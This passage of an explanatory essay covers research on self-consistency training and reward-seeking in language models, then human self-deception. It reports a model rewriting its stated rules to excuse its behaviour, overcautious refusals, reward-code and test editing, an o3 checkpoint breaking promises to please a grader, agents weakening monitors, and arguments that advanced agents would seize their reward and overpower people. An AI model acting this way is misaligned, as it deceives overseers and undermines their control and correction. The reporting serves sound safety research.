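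An experiment with imaginary coins shows how the method works when the scoring is exact. Pres and colleagues first trained a model to produce sequences of heads and tails for 100 named coins, each with its own bias. For half the coins, the model never saw the bias written down. They then gave it explanation training on 40 of these, scoring each stated probability p by how well it predicted the model's own flips:

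φ = [h × log p + t × log(1 − p)] / (h + t),

where h and t are the numbers of heads and tails. Suppose a coin gives 80 heads and 20 tails. Stating 0.8 scores about −0.50, while the noncommittal answer 0.5 scores −0.69. The score therefore penalises a vague answer.

Training also improved the model's reports about ten coins it had not practised describing. Pres and colleagues compared the reports with the model's own flips and found that accuracy, measured by R², rose from 0.24 to 0.64. R² is 1 for perfect reports and 0 for reports no better than always giving the average bias.

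Even this exact score can be maximised in an undesirable way. If training could change the flips freely, a model could get the maximum score of 0 by always producing heads and reporting that it does. Pres and colleagues prevented this by penalising changes to the flips while training the reports.

### Changing the behaviour or changing the rule

In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote rules about sensitive requests, such as those involving privacy or discrimination. Copies of the same model judged whether its responses followed these rules.

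Pres and colleagues measured safety with HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. To test how informative the rules were, they gave the rules to a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote new requests that, under its rule, the trained model should either refuse or answer. The second row of the table shows how often the trained model refused when it should have. The third row comes from 300 harmless requests that real users had sent to chatbots.

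| | Before training | Explanation training | Mixed training | Behaviour training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on HarmBench | 15% | a smaller reduction | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Refused when the rule predicted refusal | 36% | 92% | 91% | 62% |
| Refused harmless requests | 1% | 3% | 7% | 10% |

Behaviour training nearly eliminated successful attacks, but the model refused about 30 of the 300 harmless requests, up from three. Explanation training made refusals much more predictable, and the model still answered 99% of the requests its rules allowed. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed within about two percentage points of the original.

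One training example shows how differently the two kinds of training can reach agreement. A user asks the model to read applicants' personal statements and point out candidates from minority backgrounds who might struggle with a university's "traditional values". The original model's rule prohibits content that promotes discrimination, but the model offers to do the analysis anyway, and φ is 0.

After behaviour training, the model refuses, and φ rises to 1. After explanation training, φ also rises to 1, but the model still agrees to help. Its rule now prohibits only things like instructions for suicide, recipes for explosives and the addresses of public figures. In another example, a user asks for a company policy giving an AI assistant final control over which projects come first. Explanation training replaces a rule about the model's own workings with one against hacking credit cards and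 describing suicide methods, and the model writes the policy.

If a model is checked against its own stated rule, explanation training changes the rule until the model's existing behaviour passes. The judges should have caught this, because they were instructed to reject any rule that addressed a different topic from the request, but all eight accepted the new rules in both examples.

This also affects how to read the improvement from 36% to 92%. Gemini wrote its test requests from the trained rules, so a rule that prohibited only severe crimes would lead it to write requests that most safety-trained models refuse. Another test avoids this problem by using 400 borderline requests that Gemini wrote without seeing the rules. Gemini correctly predicted the explanation-trained model's behaviour about 73% of the time without the rules and about 95% of the time with them (calculated from the reported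 gain). The rules therefore helped, though perhaps mainly by showing that the model would assist with almost anything short of a serious crime. An auditor would want to know that, even though it would be a poor standard for the model to follow.

After behaviour training, the rules did not help Gemini make these predictions. It was right 78.5% of the time without them and about 72% with them. Pres and colleagues explain that the untrained rules were vague, so training the model to satisfy them made it generally more cautious, which Gemini could predict without reading any rule. A comparison model, trained to write responses it would endorse but given no stated rule, did slightly better than the behaviour-trained model on the test in the table's second row.

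### Why a vague rule always passes

In early versions of the method, rules often drifted toward "be safe" for every type of request. The model may have followed this rule by its own standard of safety, but nobody could use it to predict what the model would do.

Suppose a user writes, "I've lost the key to my shed. How do I pick the padlock?" The model can explain or refuse, and a judge compares its response with one of two rules.

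| Stated rule | The model explains | The model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| "I will be safe." | passes, because the owner needs to get in | passes, because the user might be a burglar |
| "I explain how to open a lock if the user says it is theirs." | passes | fails |

The judge can find a reason to approve either response under the first rule, which is vague. Suppose the model responds to seven out of ten similar requests by explaining. The specific rule then earns an average reward of 0.7, while the vague one earns 1. Explanation training will therefore favour the vague rule, even though the specific one is more informative. Behaviour training doesn't help, because both responses earn the same reward under the vague rule.

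Another easy way for a model to match its stated rule perfectly is to claim to refuse every request and then do so, though this makes it useless. Refusal can also satisfy much narrower rules, because most rules about harm are prohibitions, and a model that does nothing breaks none of them. After mixed training, the model refused to assess the university applicants and still earned full marks, even though its rule prohibited only things like graphic violence and stated that the model was willing to give neutral and informative responses.

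*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper that set out the general approach, warned that training for consistency could produce overly conservative models that merely avoid contradicting themselves. It recommended combining consistency training with another objective, such as helpfulness, or limiting how far the model can move from its starting point, and Self-CTRL does both.

### Preventing empty agreement

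Pres, Ruis and colleagues first asked the model what it would and would not write, and under what conditions, instead of asking for a general principle. They also sorted 46 overlapping principles into ten broad categories, so that the model had less opportunity to give the same rule for every kind of request.

They then replaced the single judge with a jury of eight copies of the model, each given different instructions, four favouring an ethical theory such as utilitarianism and four opposing one. The score is the average of their probabilities for "yes". If six jurors give a probability near 1 that explaining how to pick a padlock is consistent with "be safe", and two give a probability near 0, the explanation scores about 0.75, while a response that clearly follows a specific rule can score 1. Averaging penalises vagueness only when the jurors disagree. Since all eight are the same small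 model, they may share a mistaken reading, as they seem to have done with the applicants.

Pres and colleagues originally wanted each juror to estimate how likely a response was under the rule, as in the coin experiment. But the estimates varied too little to be useful, and jurors tended to judge whether a response was good instead of applying the rule. The researchers settled for asking whether the response complied, which they consider the method's biggest limitation. This question doesn't penalize a rule for fitting many possible responses, whereas a likelihood estimate would, because the rule's probability would have to be divided among them.

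To discourage unnecessary refusals, they added a second judge to behaviour training:

reward = jury score + 0.4 × engagement score.

The engagement score is high if the model tries to help or if the rule gives it a good reason to refuse. This extra reward works best when the rule is already specific. Under the rule "I will not help anyone open a lock that isn't theirs", both refusing and explaining can satisfy the jury in the shed case. If both judges give whole points, explaining earns 1.4 and refusing earns 1. Under "be safe", however, the engagement judge might decide that the rule justifies refusal, and both responses would earn 1.4.

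The last countermeasure limits drift, which can occur because the same network writes both rules and responses, so training one can accidentally change the other. Pres and colleagues penalised changes to the rules during behaviour training and changes to the responses during explanation training, but used no such penalty in mixed training. They also continued ordinary instruction training whenever they updated behaviour. These measures did not prevent the rise in refusals of harmless requests, and the penalty in explanation training protected the behaviour but not the rule's standards.

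### Examples on both sides of the rule

Even a specific rule can go untested if the training requests all fall on one side of its boundary. Suppose the model answers 100 requests about locks, all from the locks' owners. Its responses fit both a rule that it answers owners but refuses burglars and a rule that it answers everyone. To distinguish these rules, the training data must include requests that the model refuses as well as requests that it answers.

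Pres and colleagues ran into this problem when they repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B. The model complied with most of the training requests, and its jury was nearly unanimous from the start. Agreement between rules and responses still rose, but explanation training made the model's behaviour only slightly easier to predict. The model almost always answered the requests it should have answered under its rule, but often failed to refuse those it should have refused. Pres and colleagues recommend adding requests near the boundary, which they have not yet tried.

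More examples would not reveal very rare behaviour. They also would not cover people who deliberately search for exceptions to a rule, which the experiments did not test.

### When the standard holds

A self-check can hold the model to a standard when training can change the behaviour but not the standard. Constitutional AI meets this condition because people write the principles and the judges stay fixed. Behaviour training comes close because it penalises changes to the rules. In explanation training, the behaviour stays roughly fixed and training changes the standard instead. That is appropriate if the aim is an accurate description, but a high score then doesn't show whether the behaviour is acceptable. When both can change, the score alone doesn't show which one did.

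A fixed standard must also rule out some responses the model might plausibly give, which "be safe" rarely does. It must be a good standard too, because a model can be consistently bad. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods that train a model to give consistent outputs, for example across several attempts or different wordings of a question. They applied these to 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced reward hacking but tended to increase sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to a maths problem. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes unstable bad behaviour but reinforces the stable kind.

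Models may learn to describe themselves accurately even if their training explanations aren't updated as they change. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain which parts of an input had affected their behaviour, using a fixed set of explanations from earlier versions. The models' new explanations often matched their current behaviour better than they matched the earlier versions' behaviour, as long as the old explanations remained sufficiently correlated with the current behaviour.

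Developers could also use the two directions of Self-CTRL in sequence. They could use explanation training to find out what a model does, have people correct the resulting rules, and then use behaviour training with the corrected rules held fixed. Pres and colleagues suggest using the explanations to find behaviour that needs correcting, but they did not test this sequence. People would have to notice when a rule about discrimination had turned into a rule about explosives, which the jury failed to do.

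## Whether training makes a model seek its own score

Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker and the hedonistic agent pursue a high score by definition. Nobody defines a language model's goals this way. Training adjusts its network to make high-scoring behaviour more common, but researchers disagree about whether the resulting model will seek the score itself.

### The box and the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably try to take control of its reward. Its example is a magic box whose screen shows how well things are going in the world as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the screen, and the agent's reward is the number the camera records.

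The agent has to work out whether its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera sees, since its experience so far fits both. It can test this by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward jumps to 1, the agent can get the most reward by leaving the paper there and stopping anyone from removing it.

This test is worth doing even if the agent assigns a low probability to success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the box usually shows 0.7, the test wastes effort worth 0.1, and the agent has 1,000 steps left. If the agent assigns the camera hypothesis a probability of 1%, the expected gain is 0.01 × (1 − 0.7) × 1,000 = 3, which is thirty times the value of the wasted effort.

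The full argument has six assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about its environment.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and plans rationally under uncertainty.
- It has no strong built-in bias toward the hypothesis its designers had in mind.
- Testing the two hypotheses costs little, whichever is true.
- An agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out.
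- A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker opponent in any game that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead to the conclusion that the agent would put the paper in front of the camera. Cohen and colleagues need the last two for their more alarming conclusion, that the agent would overpower people who tried to interfere and keep using more resources to protect its reward. They accept that most of the assumptions are open to dispute or that designers might avoid them. For example, an agent that planned only ten steps ahead would expect to gain 0.03 from the test, which is less than it would lose by running the test.

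### Reward as reinforcement

Cohen and colleagues also assume that the agent plans in order to get reward. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, an essay from the same year, Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning doesn't produce such agents by default. According to Turner, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and these need not include any thought of reward.

Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts trash in a bin. The robot's network is processing trash, bins and arm movements at those moments, so each press strengthens habits such as reaching for trash when it comes into view. Later the robot may learn how the button works and realise that it could press the button itself. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but nothing in its training so far has given it a reason to want that. Like the realistic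 agent, it might even avoid the button, because if it started pressing the button all day, it would pick up less trash.

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, start from a similar picture of training but give more weight to the possibility that reward becomes a goal. They describe reinforcement learning as strengthening whatever patterns of thought lead to reward. Such a pattern might be a circuit that makes a robot grab nearby trash, or a motivation that favours any action the model believes will earn reward. If a model sometimes thinks about how its work will be scored, and scores higher when it does, training will make this thinking more common.

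The disagreement arises partly because people are discussing different agents. AIXI is defined to maximize reward, while a language model has no such goal built in, though it may learn one. Turner also points out that human brains learn from reward, yet people don't usually make reward their overriding aim. This is weak evidence about machines, because human motivation probably has many sources besides reward learning.

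### Searching for an evaluator's mistakes

Turner's *Don't Align Agents to Evaluations of Plans*, also from 2022, is about agents that do aim at a score. Dewey proposed fixing the reward-seeker by having the agent judge plans with its own evaluator. But if the agent aims to find the plan its evaluator scores highest, it has a reason to look for plans that the evaluator misjudges.

Suppose the cleaning robot's evaluator gives a score of 0.95 to the best plan that actually cleans the floor. One plan in a million scores 1 by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator, for example by covering the dirt with a film that looks like clean floor. If the robot considers ten random plans, it has about one chance in 100,000 of finding a flawed one. If it considers ten million, it will find about ten and choose one of them. A more powerful search therefore makes this robot worse at cleaning, even though the robot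 never alters the evaluator.

For the robot that wants a high evaluation, the film is the best plan available. A robot that cares about the floor would have no reason to look for flaws to exploit in the same evaluator. If it noticed that the evaluator was wrong about the film, it would reject the plan, and it might limit its own search to avoid such mistakes.

The second kind of robot can make mistakes too, because it still chooses plans by its own estimates and can be misled by a flaw it fails to notice. Designers would also need to know how to train a robot to care about the floor. And training alone can produce behavior that exploits an evaluator's mistakes. Models have learned to write wrong answers that their own judges accepted, though there was no sign that the models were looking for the judges' mistakes.

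### Models that edited their reward code

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) was an early test of whether language models that learn to game simple checks will go on to edit their own reward. Researchers trained a model on a series of tasks with flawed rewards. In the first, it could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views, and in later ones by editing a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. The final task, used only for testing, gave the model access to code for its own training, including the file that calculated its reward.

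After training on the whole series, the model edited the reward calculation in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In seven of those trials, it also changed tests that could have revealed the edit. A control model, trained only to be helpful, never edited the calculation in 100,000 trials, compared with about 137 edits expected at the first model's rate. Training the first model to stop gaming the early tasks made the edits rarer but didn't eliminate them, and adding rewards for harmless behaviour didn't prevent them.

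The transcripts look less sinister than the counts. The reward file contained only a function that always returned −10, which would make no sense in a working training system. In most of the 45 trials, the model noticed that something was wrong with the file and seemed to do its best with a confusing task, without trying to deceive anyone.

The control model saw the same strange file and did not edit it, so the earlier tasks must have changed the trained model's behaviour. They may have taught it to seek reward, or only to edit files without permission. To tell these apart, researchers would have to change what the model believed about its reward and see whether its behaviour changed too.

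### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues used this approach on OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. They work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The check in their study is a grader, an automated process that scores a model's work during training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour.

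A model that seeks its grader's approval and one that tries to do what its developers intend will behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers therefore needed models that believed the grader and the developers disagreed. They could have described the disagreement in a prompt, but a model may recognise such a prompt as a test. GPT-5.5 did when they tried this, and it wrote the code in the style users preferred. Another model followed the users' preference because it thought graders would reward that.

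Instead, they used synthetic document finetuning, which continues a model's training on invented documents that treat a false claim as true. One set of about 4,600 memos, articles and transcripts described an OpenAI grader that preferred list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python. The documents never showed a model responding to the grader, because the model being trained might simply have copied that response.

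Teaching a model a single false belief left it ambiguous whose preferences the model was following. In early experiments, the researchers taught a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership that European Union law required comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership supported EU law and began to use comprehensions. A model could similarly adopt the grader's preference because it assumed that users shared it.

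The researchers solved this by teaching each model two opposite preferences at once. One copy might learn that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, while a second copy learns the reverse. They then calculated

grader gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − R(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer f),

where f is a feature such as comprehensions and R is the share of solutions that contain it. If comprehensions appear in 70% of the first copy's solutions and 40% of the second's, the gap is 30 percentage points. A model that follows the users instead has a negative gap. For most comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, because a rate already near 0 or 100% has little room to move.

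They first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The original model already leaned that way, and the training may have been too weak to overcome this.

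They also tested two models that had learned to edit unit tests after Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, rewarded them for passing the tests. For comprehensions, the average grader gap was 86 points in the version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. In the version of Kimi K2.5, it was 15, compared with 2. The invented documents didn't mention editing tests, so these models seem to have learned something broader from the cheating than how to edit tests.

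### What changed during o3's training

The researchers then took four checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages, from one reinforcement learning run that was meant to make o3 more capable and included no safety training. They finetuned each checkpoint into 36 models, one for each combination of three features of coding style, six pairs of authorities and two directions of disagreement. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, which served as a control.

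On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whichever authority opposed it. The gaps changed much less when the grader was not involved, so the later checkpoints were not simply more responsive to every authority in the documents. The increase was clear for short Python tasks and for a task that involved breaking a promise. It was smaller and less consistent in two other sets, and the researchers don't know why.

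Preferences about coding style are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with preferences about honesty. In the promise task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool it needed to finish the job. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing at any cost and OpenAI leaders who demanded honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

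| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the job finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded finishing therefore barely changed its behaviour, while learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise nearly every time, against its leaders' wishes. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model break its promise much less often, probably because they discussed honesty so much. The pattern was similar in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

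In one transcript that the researchers selected, the late checkpoint wrote that OpenAI's leaders considered any broken commitment a failure. It raised the possibility that it was being tested on keeping commitments, rejected this because a grader that ran unit tests would fail an honest admission, and then made the promise and broke it.

Written reasoning like this would have been a poor way to measure the change. In separate tests for reward-seeking, two of the o3 checkpoints wrote about their graders at nearly the same rate, in 30% and 32% of transcripts. A model can also act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it.

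### How far the o3 result reaches

The o3 result comes from a single training run. Højmark and colleagues tested whether later checkpoints might have learned the documents better, or recalled them more often because they reasoned for longer, and found that neither explained the increase. But they had no second run with different rewards, so they can't say which part of the training caused the increase. The invented documents may also have been more convincing about one authority than another. That could distort the size of any one gap, but it wouldn't explain why the gap grew between checkpoints that were given the same documents.

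The study tested behaviour mostly on short programming tasks. In more complex tasks, models may fail to recall a belief that they can state correctly when asked. The finetuned model might also differ from the original in more than its beliefs about graders. Future models may notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

The method also doesn't show why a model sides with its grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid modification or gain influence later. Following a grader's preferences is also different from taking control of the grader, so the study supports only part of what Cohen and colleagues predict. It does show that reinforcement learning can produce a model whose behaviour depends on what it believes will be rewarded. This is compatible with Turner's account of how reward works, but makes it harder to assume that a model won't adopt reward as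 a goal.

In the first replication attempt, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo may not have become reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough. Even Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

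Højmark and colleagues also report evidence from the internal activity of Anthropic's models. During Claude Opus 4.8's training, a monitor of this activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. This suggests that the representation was helping the model score well, in which case training should strengthen it.

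Real incidents are harder to interpret than these experiments. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the systems monitoring them, and said it had no satisfying explanation.

### How a trait spreads in training

If thinking about the grader raises a model's score, an equation from population genetics can estimate how quickly the habit will spread. Let p be the share of a model's attempts that show some trait, and let g be the average reward of those attempts minus the average reward of the others. In a simple model with small updates of size η,

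change in p ≈ η × p(1 − p) × g.

The equation becomes simpler with the log-odds of the trait, L = log(p/(1 − p)):

change in L ≈ η × g.

Suppose η = 0.5 and g = 0.02, so that L rises by 0.01 with each update. A trait that starts in 1% of attempts will reach 50% after about 460 updates, and one that starts in 0.01% will take about 920. Making the trait a hundred times rarer only doubles the time, so a low starting rate offers limited protection in a long run. But training can't reward a trait that never appears in an attempt. In a run with 1,000 attempts in total, a trait with a rate of 0.01% would probably never appear.

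*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tests a similar equation on a large language model. Researchers estimated its learning constant from one run and used it to predict how much reward would rise in 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. They also predicted whether misbehaviours would become more or less common under different reward functions, using only measurements from the start of reinforcement learning.

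Training can make a trait more common even if the trait doesn't cause higher reward. Biologists use the Price equation to calculate how a trait changes from its correlation with reproductive success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to training, with reward in place of reproductive success. In a small simulation, under the same reward function, traits became more common if they tended to accompany good actions and rarer if they tended to accompany bad ones. A model might therefore start thinking about graders more often just because it already tends to do so when it works carefully.

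### When varied training favours reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij of Apollo Research and colleagues, presents a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. One such pressure may be the variety of training tasks. An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, suggests that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when the tasks are more varied.

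Suppose a developer can run 10,000 training attempts. With ten kinds of task, each kind gets 1,000 attempts, which may be enough for the model to learn a separate trick for each. With 1,000 kinds, each gets only ten, and most tricks will remain poor. But trying to work out what the grader will check could help with every task, so training can reinforce this habit in all 10,000 attempts, however many kinds there are.

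The essay explores this idea in a toy model. In each attempt, the simulated agent either reasons about reward or uses task-specific skills. Whichever approach it uses more often improves faster, and progress on one task partly carries over to similar ones. More varied training led to more reward-seeking, as long as reasoning about reward gave an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as the task-specific skills. The less often the agent reasoned about reward at first, the more varied the training had to be for that approach to take over.

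The essay acknowledges that some of its assumptions are unrealistic, including the assumption that becoming better at a task never helps an agent that reasons about reward. Dropping this assumption would make training more likely to favor reward-seeking. A reader argued in the opposite direction that reasoning about reward may depend so heavily on ordinary skill that training puts little pressure on a model to develop it separately. The reader also noted that arithmetic carries over well between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward.

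Varied training should therefore favour many kinds of useful general habits. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could favour equally. A motivation to do what the developers intend is just as general, and it earns the same reward wherever the grader rewards what they intend. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where the grader rewards something else, such as a wrong answer that looks right.

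Developers can reduce this advantage by telling the model during training that gaming the check is acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. A model that follows its developers' wishes can then earn the same reward as one that seeks reward. Højmark and colleagues consider this a partial solution, because the model may still generalise badly.

Better graders would also help. Suppose a grader disagrees with the developers on 2% of tasks, and on those it gives 1 to a reward-seeking attempt and 0 to an honest one. If both earn the same reward on all other tasks, then g = 0.02, as in the earlier example. Halving the number of disagreements would not stop reward-seeking from spreading, but it would double the time this takes, from about 460 updates to 920.

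## Human self-deception and self-stimulation

Animals also learn from reward, and signals in their brains steer their behaviour. Experimenters have given rats direct access to some of these signals. People rarely have such access, but they can change the evidence they use to judge themselves.

### Rats that stimulated their own brains

The psychologist James Olds gave a rat brief electric shocks through an electrode in its brain as it explored an open area, and noticed that it kept returning to where it had received the last shock, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999). *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported that stimulating the septal area and other regions of the brain worked as a reward. Nobody definitively verified where the first rat's electrode was, but X-rays suggested a site in or near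 the septal area, toward the front of the brain, according to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*.

In later experiments, the rats controlled the current. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, describes a small box with a pedal that delivered a shock of up to half a second with each press. Without current, rats pressed the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, mostly by accident, and five times an hour or less after that. With an electrode in a rewarding place, they pressed at least 200 times in the first hour, and the highest rates reached 7,000 an hour. In one early survey of 76 electrode sites, rats worked for stimulation at 36 and avoided it at 11, and the rest had no clear effect.

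Some rats kept pressing the pedal until they were exhausted. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. To measure how badly rats wanted the current, Olds made them cross a grid that shocked their feet. Well-fed rats endured more pain to reach the pedal than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours did to reach food. *Dopamine and Beyond*, a later review, confirms that rats will pursue this stimulation over food and water.

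The popular picture of a rat that can never stop stimulating its own brain is accurate for only some electrode sites. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, deep in the brain, showed no sign of having had enough. Rats with electrodes farther forward slowed down greatly in long sessions. One of them pressed the pedal about 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session, and only about as many times when it had the pedal for 24 hours.

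Food normally affects the brain's reward system through the senses and the body. The electrode gives that system a false input, so pressing the pedal resembles bypassing a check. The rats did not discover this shortcut themselves, because someone else had installed the electrode and the pedal. They also had to experience the current before they would work for it, which fits Turner's account of reward as something that strengthens earlier behaviour. But they came to anticipate it. In a maze with a pedal at the end, the rats' first run of the day took over 100 seconds on the first day and about 12 seconds on the fourth, before they had received any current that day.

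### Wanting without liking

The rats' pedal pressing shows that they would work for the stimulation, which neuroscientists call "wanting", but it doesn't prove that they felt pleasure, which is called "liking". *On the physiology of jouissance* describes how researchers measure the two in rats. They measure wanting by how much effort a rat will make to get a reward, and liking by its facial expressions, because rats react to pleasant and unpleasant tastes with expressions that some other species share.

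Measures of wanting and liking can change independently. Raising levels of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, makes rats run more eagerly toward sweet food and eat more of it. Yet according to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, changing dopamine does not reliably change liking in animals or people. Liking depends more on small hotspots in the brain. *The Role of Mu-Opioids for Reward and Threat Processing in Humans* reports that injecting an opioid drug into these hotspots makes rats show more liking for food. Berridge and Robinson, the researchers who proposed the distinction between wanting and liking, describe the wanting systems as large and robust and the liking systems as smaller and fragile, as quoted in *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice*.

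An electrode could make a rat press a lever thousands of times for something it hardly enjoys, so the pressing rate is not a reliable measure of how much pleasure the rat felt.

### Cheating on a medical test

People usually have to influence their internal signals less directly. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) asked 38 students to hold a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could bear. They then told the students, falsely, that there are two types of heart and that one goes with a longer, healthier life. They told some students that people with the better heart tolerate cold water for longer after exercise, and told others the opposite. After a minute on an exercise bicycle, the students put their arms back in the water.

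Most students' tolerance changed in the direction they believed was a sign of health. Changing how long they kept an arm in cold water couldn't improve their hearts, so they had changed the test result without changing what the test was supposed to measure. Most also denied having tried to influence the result. According to the website Exploring Your Mind, 29 of the 38 denied it, and 60% of those concluded that they had a healthy heart. The few who admitted it were less confident in the diagnosis, according to the Stanford University News Service, and Tversky described the denial as an essential step toward believing the good news.

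In a second experiment, 315 students each read one of two theories about which voters decide an election. Under one theory, a student who voted could take this as a sign that like-minded people would vote too. Students who read this theory were more likely to say they would vote, although one vote had the same effect on the result under both theories.

*Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, 2010) tested the same idea by having people move a cursor to a dot on a screen. Some participants read that fast movers tend to be more intelligent, and others read that slow movers do. According to *The Effect of Negative Feedback on Positive Beliefs in Self-Deception* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), the first group moved faster than the second, and participants denied that the information had affected them. The difference disappeared when the computer displayed their exact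 speed instead of a vague label such as "fast" or "normal". Vague feedback leaves room for a flattering interpretation, just as a vague rule lets a language model approve almost any response.

### Taking credit for the answer key

The students in the cold water got no later evidence of whether their hearts were healthy, but in 2011 Chance, Norton, Gino and Ariely studied a belief that people could soon check. National Geographic's *People don’t know when they’re lying to themselves* describes how they gave a test to 76 students, half of whom had an answer key at the bottom of the page. All the students then predicted their scores on a longer test without a key. Those who had seen the answers predicted 81% on average, and the others predicted 72%. The two groups did equally well on the second test.

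In another version, participants could earn up to $20 for scoring well and predicting their scores accurately. Those who had seen the answers still predicted too high and earned less as a result, which suggests that they were not giving high predictions just to avoid admitting they had used the answers. Another 36 people only imagined taking the tests. They expected the answer key to raise their score on the first test, but not their prediction for the second.

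In *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, the same four researchers later examined how long the inflated belief lasts (Chance, Gino and colleagues, 2015). In the first study, 71 people took four ten-question quizzes and earned 25 cents for each correct answer. Half had an answer key for the first quiz and were told they could check their answers but should do their own work. This group averaged 7.89 on that quiz, compared with 4.51 for the control group. Before each later quiz, everyone looked over the questions, could see that there was no key, and predicted their score.

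| Average score out of 10 | Quiz 2 | Quiz 3 | Quiz 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the key: predicted | 6.28 | 5.72 | 5.53 |
| Had the key: actual | 4.94 | 5.06 | 5.11 |
| Control group: predicted | 5.46 | 5.06 | 5.03 |
| Control group: actual | 5.00 | 4.77 | 4.86 |

The people who had used the key overestimated their next score by 1.34 points, then by 0.66 and finally by 0.42, which was no longer statistically significant. Their belief was never complete, since they predicted much less than the 7.89 they had just scored. The control group also overestimated slightly, but not significantly. In a second study with 148 people, Chance and colleagues had participants take one quiz without a key, then supplied a key again for the third quiz, and the inflated predictions returned on the fourth.

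Another explanation, less favourable to the researchers' theory, is that the participants made an honest mistake. Someone who answers questions with the key in view can't easily tell afterwards which ones they would have got right without it. A study described by the British Psychological Society shows how strong this confusion, or pretence, can be. Participants with access to the answers got 14% of some very difficult questions right, although nobody in an earlier group without the answers had got any right. They also tended to say they had known those answers all along.

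A personality questionnaire gives some evidence that the overestimates in the 2015 study had a motive. People who scored high on a scale of self-deception made most of them, while scores on a scale of the wish to impress others were unrelated to them. This makes lying to the researchers a less likely explanation, but honest mistakes remain possible, because people who score high on self-deception may simply be more confident in their memories.

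Independent replications are especially useful here because other researchers have questioned data in work by Gino and Ariely, who have both maintained that they never fabricated data (Freakonomics Radio, *Why Is There So Much Fraud in Academia?*). Gino's three co-authors on the 2015 paper said she was not involved in collecting its data. They said this to Many Co-Authors, a project about the data behind Gino's papers, which passes on such answers without vetting them.

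Liu and colleagues repeated the basic experiment in China with 47 students, who had to say which half of a rectangle contained more dots. Students given answer hints on the first ten pictures predicted they would get 33.8 of the next 50 right, but got 19.9. Students without hints predicted 27.0 and got 20.7. In a second experiment, negative feedback after the first test removed the difference between the groups' predictions.

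The results from China suggest a simple way the belief could arise. Students with hints thought they had got 6.57 of the first ten right, equivalent to 32.9 out of 50. Students without hints thought they had got 5.46, equivalent to 27.3. Both groups seem to have multiplied their estimated score by five, and the group with hints didn't lower the result to account for losing them. The main error, then, was to treat a score obtained with help as a measure of ability. A wish to be good at the task may have encouraged that error, but students could have made it without one.

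### An actor and an interpreter

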